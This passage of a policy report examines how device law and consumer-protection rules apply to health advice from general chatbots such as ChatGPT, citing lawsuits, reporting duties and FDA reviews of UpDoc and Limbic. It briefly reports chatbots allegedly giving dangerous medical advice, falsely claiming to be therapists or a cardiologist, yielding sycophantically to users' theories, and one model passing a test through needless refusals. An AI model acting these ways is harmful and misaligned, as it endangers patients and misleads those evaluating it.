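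California has grouped many of the suits over GPT-4o into a single proceeding in San Francisco, according to Tech Justice Law's *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP*. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) reports that families were still pursuing their cases there on 1 December. No court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT's advice caused Nelson's or Wan's death.

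### What device law would have required

If ChatGPT's health function were a device, OpenAI would have had to tell the FDA about all three cases, probably within weeks of hearing of them. Under 21 CFR 803, a manufacturer must report when it learns of information that "reasonably suggests" its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It has 30 calendar days to do so, or five working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health or if the FDA has asked for faster reports.

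The threshold is deliberately low, and a device "contributes" even if the cause was user error or inadequate labelling. OpenAI therefore could not refuse to report on the ground that the man should never have eaten a cleaning chemical. A report is not an admission that the device was at fault. Hospitals must separately report deaths and serious injuries among their patients within ten working days, while patients and doctors in private practice can report voluntarily.

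The EU's Medical Device Regulation has shorter deadlines. A manufacturer must report a serious public health threat within 2 days of learning of it, a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in someone's health within 10 days, and any other serious incident within 15 days. The definition of a serious incident includes those that lead to harm "directly or indirectly", which suits a product whose only output is advice.

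These would have been the deadlines if OpenAI had first heard of each case on the day it became public, and if the EU's rules had applied:

| Case | Became public | FDA deadline | EU deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bromide poisoning | 5 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 15 August 2025 |
| Sam Nelson | 12 May 2026 | 11 June 2026 | 22 May 2026 |
| Bowen Wan | 27 October 2026 | 26 November 2026 | 6 November 2026 |

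The bromide case is the least certain of the three to count as a serious injury under American law, which requires that the injury be life-threatening, cause permanent damage or need treatment to prevent permanent damage. The EU's definition also covers temporary harm.

A manufacturer's duty to investigate each event and evaluate its cause may matter more than the reporting deadlines. OpenAI is the only party that might have been able to retrieve the conversation in the bromide case, if the man had not deleted it.

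Manufacturers must also report malfunctions that hurt nobody but would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. This requirement could be unmanageable for a chatbot's maker. If OpenAI's monitors found one reportable answer per million among a billion health messages a week, that would mean 1,000 reports a week. The FDA already receives more than two million device reports a year.

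Under 21 CFR 806, a manufacturer that corrects or withdraws a device to reduce a health risk must generally tell the FDA within ten working days. Most recalls are voluntary, but the agency can order one if a device would probably cause serious harm or death. OpenAI retired GPT-4o without having to tell any device regulator whether safety was a reason. If the EU had regulated GPT-4o as a device, OpenAI would also have had to notify users of any safety-related withdrawal and report any significant rise in less serious incidents.

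Regulating an assistant's health function as a device would not guarantee injury reporting in the United States. If the FDA placed the function under enforcement discretion, as it has with simple symptom checkers, it would normally not enforce the reporting rules either.

Europe has a partial substitute in the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents, which include deaths and serious harm to health. The reports go to the European Commission's AI Office and are not public. Under the code of practice that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, companies have ten days to report a death.

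### The records that exist instead

OpenAI's published figures on factual errors in its health answers do not include the number of people harmed. Case reports describe injuries well, but they are published only if a doctor thinks to ask about chatbots and a journal's editors find the case interesting. Bromide poisoning is unusual enough to publish, but the death of a man who took an antacid on a chatbot's advice and had a heart attack at home would not be.

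Lawsuits have the opposite bias, because lawyers choose cases with severe injuries, sympathetic victims and surviving chat logs. But lawsuits can bring out evidence that nobody else can get, since a court can order OpenAI to hand over conversations and internal safety tests. The parties may still keep this evidence confidential or settle before a trial.

ECRI, an independent non-profit patient-safety organisation, put the misuse of AI chatbots first in its list of health technology hazards for 2026. It chooses hazards using incident investigations, reporting databases and its own tests, according to ECRI's *Examining the greatest health technology threats of 2026*. An ECRI officer said in a webinar that the top hazard isn't even a medical device, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026*. ECRI deliberately tested ordinary chatbots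 such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok rather than products designed for health, such as ChatGPT Health.

The ranking is ECRI's judgement about priorities and doesn't measure injuries. RISE's *AI chatbot misuse tops annual list of health technology hazards* gives ECRI's reasons as rapid adoption, lack of oversight and growing evidence of unsafe advice. ECRI can warn hospitals, but it can't make OpenAI disclose an incident or change a product.

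### Why nobody can calculate a rate of harm

The injury rate is the number of injuries caused by chatbots divided by the number of people who could have been injured. The first number is unknown because most injuries probably go unrecognised. The man with bromide poisoning at first told the hospital that he took no medicines or supplements, and his use of ChatGPT came up only after his psychosis improved. If he had died on the first day, his doctors might never have learned of it.

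The second number can't simply be ChatGPT's 300 million weekly health users, because most of them don't ask about anything life-threatening. Only a tiny group asks about stopping an epilepsy drug, and OpenAI has not published its size.

Even a perfect count of injuries among chatbot users wouldn't show how many the chatbot's advice had caused. Sudden unexpected death in epilepsy kills about one in 1,000 adults with the condition each year. If 100,000 adults with epilepsy asked ChatGPT about their health, roughly 100 of them would die this way within a year even if its advice had no effect. Some would have changed their medication shortly before, and their chat logs might make the advice look responsible. To measure the effect of the advice, a researcher would need to compare the 100,000 users with similar people who didn't use a chatbot.

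Even if reporting were mandatory, the reports alone would not show how often assistants' health advice injures people. The FDA warns of this limit in its own device reports. Reports are better at revealing patterns, such as several people stopping an anti-seizure drug with an assistant's help. A pattern like that would justify an investigation long before anyone could estimate a rate.

The benefits are even less visible. If ChatGPT tells the man of 58 to call an ambulance and he survives, no journal will publish his case and he will have no reason to sue. The records would show the same ten deaths for a product that killed ten people and saved a hundred as for one that killed ten and saved nobody. A regulator who relied on these records could shut down the first product and cause more deaths than the shutdown prevented. For the same reason, OpenAI can't defend its product by pointing to the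 small number of lawsuits or to grateful users. Measuring the net effect requires trials or large comparisons of medical records.

### Who can act without device law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the US ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which applies whether or not a product is a medical device. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) first reported that the agency sent demands for documents to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The FTC also planned to make executives testify. The marketing materials could show whether a company promised more safety than it delivered, although health advice is not the stated focus of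 the demands.

The agency can compel documents and testimony, with a court's help if a company refuses. If it wins a case, it can get an order that bans misleading claims or requires scientific evidence for future health claims, and it can seek fines if the company breaks that order. It usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban, and it can't make OpenAI prove that an assistant is safe before release.

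State attorneys general have similar powers under their own consumer laws, often with penalties for a first offence. Eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October, and Florida had done so in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, and dangerous medical advice is one of many harms the states cite. If OpenAI lost, it could perhaps satisfy a court partly by changing how it describes ChatGPT rather than the advice ChatGPT gives patients.

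A few state laws regulate the advice more directly. Since August 2025, Illinois has banned companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The ban clearly covers an app sold as a therapist, but it is less clear whether it covers a general assistant that talks someone through a panic attack. Device law is hard to apply to ChatGPT for much the same reason.

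Since January 2026, California has prohibited AI products from implying that a licensed health professional is providing the advice. The "AI Doctor" that introduced itself as a cardiologist would violate that law, but an assistant that wrote a tapering schedule without claiming any credentials would probably comply. Wan's parents therefore rely on a different theory, that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. David Rosenthal, a Washington man, also alleges unlicensed medical advice, in a suit described in CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026). Licensing laws are written for people who could obtain a licence, so a court may be reluctant to apply them to software.

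Neither the Illinois ban nor the California rule on credentials requires a company to report injuries. From July 2027, another California law will require operators of companion chatbots to tell the state each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, but not how many of those users were later hurt.

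## Generative devices built for one medical purpose: the evidence the FDA asks for

A company that claims a medical purpose for its chatbot takes on the reporting duties that OpenAI has avoided, and it usually has to satisfy the FDA before selling the product. A few companies have begun this process with products built on language models. The requests they have received from the FDA and its advisers are the best available guide to what device review would involve for a general assistant.

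### An invented chatbot for depression

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts whose advice doesn't bind the agency, met online on 6 November 2025 to discuss generative AI for mental health. By then the FDA had authorised fewer than 20 digital mental health devices, and none of them used AI, so it asked the committee about a hypothetical device that did.

In the FDA's scenario, a doctor has diagnosed an adult with major depression. The patient has become tearful under stress and keeps refusing therapy, but is willing to try software. The doctor prescribes a program that uses a large language model to imitate a conversation with a human therapist, and the patient uses it alone at home. The FDA asked what good and harm such a product might do. It also asked what evidence the maker should supply before selling it, whether benchmarking could replace some of that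 evidence, and what the maker should monitor once the product is on sale.

The agency then broadened the hypothetical product's uses and users. First, the maker would sell it without a prescription to people who already had a diagnosis. Next, the program would itself diagnose depression in people who had not seen a professional, and then diagnose and treat several conditions "related to sadness". Finally, the FDA asked about users aged 21 and younger. Each step makes the product more like ChatGPT, which already talks to adults and teenagers about any kind of sadness without a prescription. The main legal difference is that the hypothetical product's maker claims that it treats depression.

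### What the panel wanted to see

Depression often improves in patients who receive a placebo, so makers of these devices typically run randomised trials with a control group. For an app, the control may be a sham, a second app that looks similar and takes as long to use but lacks the part meant to treat the patient. A convincing sham chatbot is hard to build because an ordinary friendly conversation may comfort a lonely person. Craven (2025), in *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel*, reports that the psychiatrist John Torous raised this problem and mentioned possible comparisons, including chatting with a bot about something non-medical, taking a medicine and going for a walk.

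The choice of control group could decide the result. If the control group has pleasant chats about an unrelated subject, such as football, the trial measures only what the therapeutic technique adds, and a helpful product might look ineffective. If the control group gets nothing, almost any sympathetic conversation might look effective. Neither trial would show whether the patients would have done better on an antidepressant.

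For the version sold without a prescription, panel members wanted randomised trials run independently of the developer. Ray Dorsey, who directs a brain health centre in New York, also asked for "years of safety data across thousands of individuals". Even if 3,000 people used the product and none came to serious harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about one in 1,000 (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3/3,000), or 300 people among 300,000 users. The maker would also probably have replaced the model before the trial ended. OpenAI retired GPT-4o less than two years after releasing it.

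Several members wanted clinicians to oversee the product. Wayne Goodman, a psychiatrist at Baylor College of Medicine, said that as the prescriber he would need regular reports on a patient's progress. He would limit any over-the-counter version to mild depression. Jessica Jackson of the charity Mental Health America didn't think automated therapy was ready for sale over the counter, even with oversight.

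Omer Liran of Cedars-Sinai hospital in Los Angeles pointed out that if a user mentions self-harm, an over-the-counter chatbot does not call 911 and leaves the patient to seek help. The law firm Sidley's *U.S. FDA and CMS Actions on Generative AI-Enabled Mental Health Devices* (2025) reports that members particularly wanted assurance that the product would alert a qualified person in a crisis. ChatGPT does not always show its crisis banner, and when it does, the user must still take the next step.

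The members were most worried about children. "Our committee is so concerned that we don't know what to say," said the chair, Ami Bhatt, though she also called children's lack of access to care "incredibly unfair". Jackson wanted a version that is designed for the child's age, switches itself off after a set time, and has a specialist monitoring the conversations. Chevon Rariy, a clinical executive, noted that there was no evidence on such a product in children and said the standard would have to be very high.

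The panel thought a chatbot could help people who are waiting for a clinician or live where there are none, and that its transcripts would record treatment in unusual detail. Thomas Maddox of BJC HealthCare said that nobody routinely collects such information from ordinary counselling sessions, so the transcripts could help developers learn which approaches work. After launch, a maker could also search the transcripts for crises the chatbot had missed, although panel members asked who would own the transcripts and what the company might do with them.

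Torous proposed assuming the worst case and requiring proof that each chatbot does not lead to it. The opposite presumption applies to general assistants, so OpenAI can offer ChatGPT until someone shows that it is a device or that it has broken some other law.

### General chatbots used as therapists

The committee also heard about products that its questions did not cover. William Agnew, an AI ethics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told it that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists, according to MedTech Dive. The same article cites a study in which nearly a quarter of language model users said they had used one for mental health. But the FDA asked about products that their makers intend for psychiatric conditions, so the committee's demands would not apply to an assistant that people merely choose to use for mental health.

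According to Sidley, the FDA said that apps intended to provide therapy for specific psychiatric disorders would need premarket review. The agency does not actively regulate an app that gives patients with anxiety a coping "skill of the day". A long conversation with ChatGPT about feeling hopeless probably carries more risk than that app, but it is harder to show that OpenAI intends the conversation as treatment.

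Reason's *Chatbots Are Not Medical Devices* argues against regulating mental health chatbots as devices. It mainly defends wellness apps such as Ash and Wysa, which offer coping skills and mindfulness exercises. Their makers say the apps do not diagnose or treat any condition. Device status would bring an annual registration fee of $11,423 and the larger cost of premarket paperwork, risk management and later reports. Reason warns that these costs would make help harder to get during a shortage of therapists. As evidence of benefit, it cites a 51% reduction in depressive symptoms with a chatbot called Therabot and a 10-week study by Ash's developers in which 72% of users reported feeling less lonely.

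The shortage of therapists is the strongest part of this argument. The legal part is also sound for an app whose design and advertising match its disclaimer. But the 51% reduction in depressive symptoms is the most impressive evidence for leaving these chatbots alone, and a company that advertised it would be claiming to treat depression, which could make its chatbot a device. The loneliness figure would be more convincing with a comparison group, because people who download an app when they feel worst often feel better ten weeks later anyway.

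Reason praises the safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic have added, but argues that specialised apps differ from ChatGPT and Claude because their makers design them specifically for sensitive conversations. That difference may be a reason to regulate the specialised apps lightly, but it is hardly a reason to leave the general assistants unregulated.

### UpDoc: conversation around a fixed protocol

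On 23 December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, a prescription app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. The agency used the 510(k) route, finding UpDoc substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an older insulin dose calculator. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes an app for patients, a web portal for clinicians, and cloud software with separate conversation and clinical services.

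Suppose the man with diabetes now needs insulin and his doctor prescribes UpDoc. In the portal, she chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, a target range for his blood glucose and a rule for changing the dose. He tells the app by voice or text what his readings are, what he ate and whether he took his insulin. The clinical service applies the doctor's rule, and the app tells him the next dose. Unless she specifies otherwise, the safeguards limit each change to 20%, so a dose of 20 units could not rise above 24 in one step. The law firm Steptoe explains in *The Weekly Inference* that a language model handles the conversation while a locked, deterministic algorithm handles the dosing. The same readings under the same plan therefore always produce the same dose.

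This design would deal well with the message in which the man reports his glucose and adds that his chest feels tight but it's probably indigestion. UpDoc does not try to diagnose him. If the doctor's protocol covers a symptom, the app follows the protocol. For any other symptom, it locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. His guess that it's indigestion makes no difference, as long as the conversation software records the tight chest as a symptom. Read literally, the same rule would also send a patient with a blocked nose to seek medical attention. That much over-triage is tolerable in an insulin app, but it would make a general assistant nearly useless.

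The company's public summary, which the FDA (2025) released with its clearance letter, lists tests of the software, its cybersecurity and its usability, and states that "No clinical testing was performed." The usability studies included patients with varying experience with technology and diabetes, as well as clinicians who would set up treatment plans. The FDA concluded that participants could perform all the critical tasks safely. Neither document gives the number of participants or the number of mistakes they made.

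The lack of a clinical trial is less worrying because doctors already know that insulin works, the doctor supplies the dosing rule, and the FDA had cleared a similar calculator before. There was also an earlier randomised trial at Stanford of voice-based insulin management, and *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, traces UpDoc back to it.

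Innolitics argues that if the dosing is deterministic, the main risk is that the language model passes wrong facts to the dose calculator. It might record a spoken "one-fourteen" as 140, or leave out a symptom of low blood sugar because the patient said his shakiness was only the coffee. The second mistake would be sycophancy, and it could lead even a reliable calculator to recommend too much insulin. The public documents report no error rate for information that patients enter by voice or chat, although the usability tests may have covered this.

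The FDA also cleared a predetermined change control plan, which lets UpDoc add new insulins, languages and ways of entering data without another submission, as long as the dosing remains deterministic and data from new sources exactly match manual entries. An exact match is a clear test for a number such as a glucose reading, but it would be much harder to write a clear test for a conversation about chest pain.

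### RecovryAI and breakthrough status

In March 2026, a startup called RecovryAI announced that the FDA had given breakthrough designation to its chatbot for patients recovering from joint replacement (Aguilar, 2026, *HHS starts phasing out Claude*). The FDA gives this status to devices that could treat or diagnose serious conditions more effectively. Their makers get more contact with FDA reviewers and priority when they apply for authorisation.

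The breakthrough designation doesn't mean that the FDA has found the product safe or effective. RecovryAI still has to meet the usual standard before it can sell the chatbot as a device, and the agency could turn it down. In June, the Congressional Research Service noted the designation but counted no authorised generative device. A patient who sees "FDA breakthrough" on a company's website could easily mistake the designation for authorisation.

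The FDA has given the same status to a few other generative tools, according to MedTech Dive, including two that interpret chest X-rays and draft reports and one that analyses pathology images. Specialists receive the output of those tools and can compare it with the image, whereas RecovryAI's chatbot talks to patients.

### The TEMPO pilot and Limbic

The FDA's TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes) pilot lets some companies offer devices to patients before authorisation. FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* explains that a company can ask the agency not to enforce certain requirements while the company collects data on its product's performance. The waiver applies only within ACCESS, a Medicare programme that pays for managing chronic conditions. The product must support clinician-supervised care for conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure, chronic pain,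 depression or anxiety, and must not pose a potentially serious risk to patients. The FDA expects to choose up to about ten American manufacturers in each of four clinical areas.

A company that the FDA is considering may have to supply safety data, performance goals and a plan for monitoring results. The company may also propose reporting harms and new risks at regular intervals, such as every six months. The FDA expects participants to apply for authorisation eventually, using the data they collect. Until then, the evidence must support a "reasonable expectation" that the device could benefit patients, a weaker standard than the reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness required in an ordinary review.

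A company can also ask the FDA not to enforce its rules on informed consent and ethics review, and the agency decides each request individually. This option is surprising in a pilot meant to find out how well products work, even if a clinician supervises every patient.

On 22 July, the FDA (2026) announced the first participant in its digital health pilot. It was Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors (Reuter, 2026, *FDA names Dexcom as first participant in digital health pilot*). Limbic, a mental health company, joined later with Unpacked, a voice agent that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy (a structured talking therapy) by telephone. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* describes scheduled 20-minute sessions that work even on a landline. Limbic's clinicians review the sessions, receive safety alerts in real time, and can take over.

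Limbic's Unpacked is the closest real product to the FDA's hypothetical one, but Limbic has considerably limited who can use it. Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026) reports that Unpacked excludes patients with suicidal thoughts, psychosis, dementia or an eating disorder, among others. Software around the language model checks each message for signs of danger and sends patients at risk to a human. It also checks each draft reply before the patient hears it.

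Limbic tested this arrangement in a randomised study published in Nature Medicine in March 2026. The 227 participants had concerns such as low mood or worry and did not report being at risk of harming themselves. Each had one live session with a human therapist, a language model on its own, or the same model inside Limbic's software. Twenty-two clinicians rated anonymous transcripts without knowing who or what had conducted each session. The models inside Limbic's software averaged 4.5 on a standard scale of therapists' competence, compared with 3.2 for the models alone, and also outscored the human therapists.

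The result is impressive, but a good transcript doesn't show that a patient recovered. The participants had only one session each, and the study excluded the people for whom a mistake would be most dangerous. Limbic ran the study itself, whereas the advisory panel had wanted independent trials for a product sold without a prescription. The low score for models on their own suggests that a general assistant may be a worse therapist than a specialised product. However, those models included GPT-4 and Llama 3, and newer ones may have closed some of the gap.

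The study also reports results for the separate safety components. The one that detects suicidal thoughts or a risk of abuse to others had an F1 score of 0.69, which combines the share of risky messages it catches with the share of its alerts that are correct. A filter would score 0.69 if it caught 95% of risky messages and 46% of its alerts were false, but also if it caught only 54% of risky messages and 5% of its alerts were false. A regulator would need both underlying numbers to tell whether a filter would annoy clinicians with false alerts or miss nearly half the messages from patients in danger.

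Innolitics concludes from Limbic's selection that the FDA found Limbic's clinical evidence sufficient to put Unpacked on the market, but this is true only by the pilot's lower standard. Limbic submitted more than 100 pages, according to Fierce Healthcare, but the public record doesn't show how the FDA assessed them.

### How many generative devices the FDA has authorised

In September 2026 a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none enabled by generative AI. Yet in June, UpDoc had announced FDA clearance for its software. The company calls it the first medical software with patient-facing large language models, according to the law firm McGuireWoods.

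The most likely explanation is that the government and the company count differently. The public documents describe UpDoc as a dose calculator with voice and chat interfaces for entering data, and never mention a language model. If the government looks at the technology that performs the medical function, UpDoc is a conventional calculator that people can talk to. The company, however, counts a language model anywhere in the product.

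In June, Innolitics considered another explanation, that UpDoc was announcing a newer clearance not yet in the FDA's database. This now seems less likely, because McGuireWoods and Steptoe both connect the announcement with the December clearance, and a new clearance for a generative product would make the September statement harder to explain. Another possibility is that the spokesperson overlooked UpDoc.

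In September 2026, there were no authorised generative devices by the government's count and one by UpDoc's. There was no public sign of another as of early December. By either count, the FDA does not appear to have authorised a device in which a generative model itself diagnoses patients or decides on their treatment. Unpacked comes much closer to doing this than UpDoc does, but it is available under enforcement discretion, without authorisation.

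### Why a general assistant can't follow them

UpDoc and Limbic limited their products until they could test them in fairly ordinary ways.

| | UpDoc | Unpacked | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Adjusting insulin | Talking therapy | Any task |
| Users | Adults with type 2 diabetes and a prescription | Medicare patients with depression or anxiety, with many exclusions | Almost anyone |
| What limits the advice | The doctor's protocol | Software that checks each message and reply | OpenAI's training and safeguards |
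| Clinician's role | Sets the plan and can review the data | Reviews sessions and can take over | None |
| Evidence for the FDA | Software and usability tests | Limbic's studies, with patient data to follow | None required |

Each restriction lets testers check something specific, such as whether patients enter their glucose correctly or whether their depression improves over 12 weeks. No single trial could test ChatGPT this way, because its users have every kind of problem and a good result for one problem would not be evidence about another.

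A small product is also much easier to supervise. If one in 1,000 of ChatGPT's weekly health users triggered an alert, clinicians would have to answer 300,000 alerts a week.

American law classifies functions separately, so OpenAI could try to certify ChatGPT one function at a time. For example, it could add an insulin feature that follows a fixed protocol like UpDoc's and submit only that feature for review. But a user who didn't like the feature's answer could open another chat and ask how many units to take. To prevent this, OpenAI would have to stop ChatGPT from answering questions about insulin doses anywhere else, and do the same for every other function it certified, making ChatGPT less general each time.

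FDA review doesn't guarantee strong evidence, even for a narrow device. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* (2026) reports on a study that found researchers had evaluated only three of more than 1,300 cleared AI devices for their effect on patients' outcomes. Many of these devices analyse scans, where accuracy may be a reasonable substitute for evidence about outcomes, but it is a worse substitute when the device is a chatbot, as the Oxford trial showed.

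### What this does to incentives

As in Europe, a company can avoid the cost of gathering evidence by claiming less about what its chatbot does. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device companies, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", and that nobody wants to be "the guinea pig". In 2024 Dexcom gave its over-the-counter glucose sensors a generative feature that makes personalised wellness recommendations, and said the feature did not need a premarket submission.

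The pressure also comes from users. Suppose the man with diabetes tells UpDoc at 11 pm that he feels dizzy, and the app locks and tells him to seek medical attention. He doesn't want to spend the night in an emergency department, so he asks ChatGPT how much insulin to take. ChatGPT may give him good advice, or even repeat what UpDoc told him. But UpDoc's safety feature would have led him to a product that no regulator has reviewed, when a mistake would be most dangerous. UpDoc's makers can't prevent this, and their usability tests might not reveal it.

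Claiming a medical purpose has commercial advantages. Doctors can prescribe UpDoc, and the company says health systems including Cleveland Clinic are starting to use it. Limbic can earn money from Medicare. Hospitals and insurers have good reason to prefer a product with evidence behind it, so a company that sells to them can earn back the cost of review.

OpenAI's consumer business depends much less on those customers. It already has hundreds of millions of users who need no prescription, and a medical claim would bring new duties without clearly attracting many more users. TEMPO makes it easier for a company like Limbic to make such a claim, which may lead to more specialised products and better evidence about them. OpenAI has little reason to join the pilot, because it accepts only devices for clinician-supervised care of specific conditions.

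## The FDA's 2026 proposal to test generative devices as clinicians are tested

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on how a company could test generative devices whose inputs are more open-ended than UpDoc's. Its main idea is to borrow from the way the medical profession tests its own members.

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* changes no rules. The FDA says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not set out the evidence the agency will expect in future applications. The FDA also leaves open whether it has the legal power to adopt these ideas or would need new powers from Congress. In the 30-page paper, the agency asks the public 26 questions.

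Many companies had expected draft guidance rather than a discussion paper. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency issued a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the key guidance followed years later. In the meantime, the FDA made policy through individual decisions, such as accepting the first predetermined change control plans in 2020, before Congress had authorised them. If generative AI follows the same course, formal guidance could be years away, and the first few companies to get products through review may influence the rules more than the discussion paper does.

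### The risk grid

The FDA suggests ranking each function on two scales, one for what it does and one for how much harm relying on a wrong answer could cause. The first scale has four levels. Non-directive information, such as a score for the risk of heart disease, leaves the user to decide what to do. Action-directing information pushes the user toward a particular action, such as going to an emergency department. The top two levels are software that acts under a clinician's supervision and software that acts alone.

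Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives several of the agency's examples:

| What the function does | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Gives information or advice | Hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy | Whether to go to the emergency department for chest pain; how to adjust basal (long-acting) insulin |
| Acts alone | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

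The grid suits chatbots better than the FDA's wellness guidance, which judges whether a product is low-risk mainly by its physical hazards. Advice about chest pain ranks high on the grid even though it is only text. When the 58-year-old man asks whether he can take an antacid and go to bed, any direct answer is action-directing, and a wrong one could kill him. If he then asks what his blood pressure tablets do, the answer is non-directive. The FDA would assess whole conversations along realistic paths because a chat that begins with information can move on to telling the user what to do.

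The FDA would judge how directive an answer is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make it less directive. An assistant that tells the man to take an antacid, go to bed and talk to his doctor if he is worried has still told him to go to bed. Judging by substance is better than the approach of the delegates at the British workshop, who thought that phrasing a diagnosis as a possibility left the decision to the user.

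Applied Clinical Trials (2026) explains that functions for patients may rank higher than the same functions for professionals because patients are less able to spot mistakes. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the rank could also differ between a generalist and a specialist. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to treating patient-facing functions as riskier by default and argues that the FDA should look at what happens between the output and a clinical decision, including whether a qualified person reviews the output. On this view, a tool that collects information for a future appointment is much safer than one that recommends changing a medicine now.

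The Chamber is right about appointments, but its argument doesn't help an assistant that answers questions about chest pain. Nobody reviews the answer before the man goes to bed, so that function would rank high by the Chamber's own test.

The grid also leaves a lot of room for disagreement about where a function belongs. The statement "Chest tightness with an aching left arm can be a sign of a heart attack" contains no instruction, but it would lead many readers to call an ambulance. The Chamber wants objective criteria and worked examples from different areas of medicine. Covington adds that the FDA has not said how much evidence it would want for each part of the grid, or how the grid relates to the existing Classes I, II and III.

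In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) compares the grid with ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. That standard combines the severity of a harm with its probability, whereas neither of the FDA's scales measures how often the software is wrong. Leaving out the error rate is reasonable if the grid only decides how much testing a product needs, since the testing should supply that rate. But it means that a very accurate chatbot and a very inaccurate one could occupy the same place on the grid.

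### The comparison with clinicians

Examiners can't test a medical student on every patient she will meet, so they test a sample of her knowledge and skills. The FDA reasons that a company likewise can't test an open-ended device on every message it might receive. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes the agency as saying its approach is "inspired, at a high level, by how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed".

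According to Innolitics, the FDA's proposal cites a 2026 paper by Patel and Blumenthal in JAMA Health Forum, a licensing framework that Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed in JAMA the same year, and a 2025 paper in Nature Medicine by Freyer and colleagues. The agency takes from this work a sequence of standardised tests, trials in increasingly realistic settings, and continued assessment in use. It does not propose to license software, and a chatbot that passed would still be a medical device with an intended use.

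The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, rejects licensing AI outright in *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*. A resolution submitted to the AMA (2026) in March proposed model legislation to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". The objection is to treating software as a doctor, and the FDA could adopt every test in its paper without doing that. But a company whose chatbot passed would probably want to advertise that it had been examined like a doctor, and patients might not distinguish that from being licensed as one.

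The Chamber dislikes the word "competency" because it suggests a general, human-like ability. The Chamber would rather have the FDA test devices on specific tasks, such as gathering information from a patient or recognising when someone needs more urgent care.

There is a good technical reason for this concern. Examiners can rely on a sample of cases because people who do well on some cases tend to do well on others. A new doctor who recognises strokes, meningitis and anaphylaxis will very probably recognise a dangerous asthma attack too. ChatGPT Health recognised textbook emergencies like the first three but usually underestimated the asthma attack. A model's test score may therefore be a weaker guide than a student's to performance on cases the test left out.

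Exams are also only part of what protects patients from unsafe doctors. A new doctor works under supervision for years, and a medical board can later take away her licence. Her mistaken belief about asthma affects her own patients, while the same mistake in a popular chatbot affects everyone who asks it about the condition, so a chatbot that matched a doctor's error rate would not be as safe for the public.

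### Ten elements to benchmark

The FDA would begin with benchmarking, in which the maker tests the product on many cases outside clinical care. The paper proposes ten elements, and the maker would choose among them according to the product's use and risk. Three cover safety, four cover clinical proficiency, two cover how well the results generalise, and one covers agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. Each element could let some failures through.

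| Element | Failures it probes | What could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising danger and escalating | Under-triage, over-triage and false reassurance, including when a patient gets worse during the conversation | Kinds of emergency that the testers left out |
| Staying within scope | Advice outside the product's purpose, under manipulation or after a long chat; needless refusals | Bad advice on permitted subjects |
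| Calibration and deferral | False confidence about contested or outdated information | Well-judged doubts that the user ignores |
| Clinical knowledge | Ignorance of current guidelines, contraindications and drug interactions | Facts the model knows but doesn't apply when a user has another theory |
| Gathering information | Missing follow-up questions, or settling on one explanation too early | Users who misunderstand the questions |
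| Calculation | Wrong doses for someone's weight or kidneys, unit errors, implausible values | A wrong value that looks plausible, such as a glucose of 140 instead of 114 |
| Communication | Confusing or coercive language, and wording that encourages over-reliance | Clear advice that people still don't follow |
| Robustness | Answers that change when a tester repeats, rewords or reorders the input, or continues for many turns | An answer that is wrong every time |
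| Subgroups | Worse results for some demographic groups, dialects, accents or levels of literacy | Problems in groups with few test cases |
| Agentic skills | Exceeding safe limits, missing a tool's errors, or acting irreversibly without a human check | Harm from steps that each look safe |

These elements cover far more than a medical exam. Measuring how long an assistant takes to escalate as symptoms develop could detect drift over a long conversation, on which there is little evidence so far. Counting needless refusals as failures would also stop a model from passing by declining to answer, as MediPhi did in the test of false medical claims.

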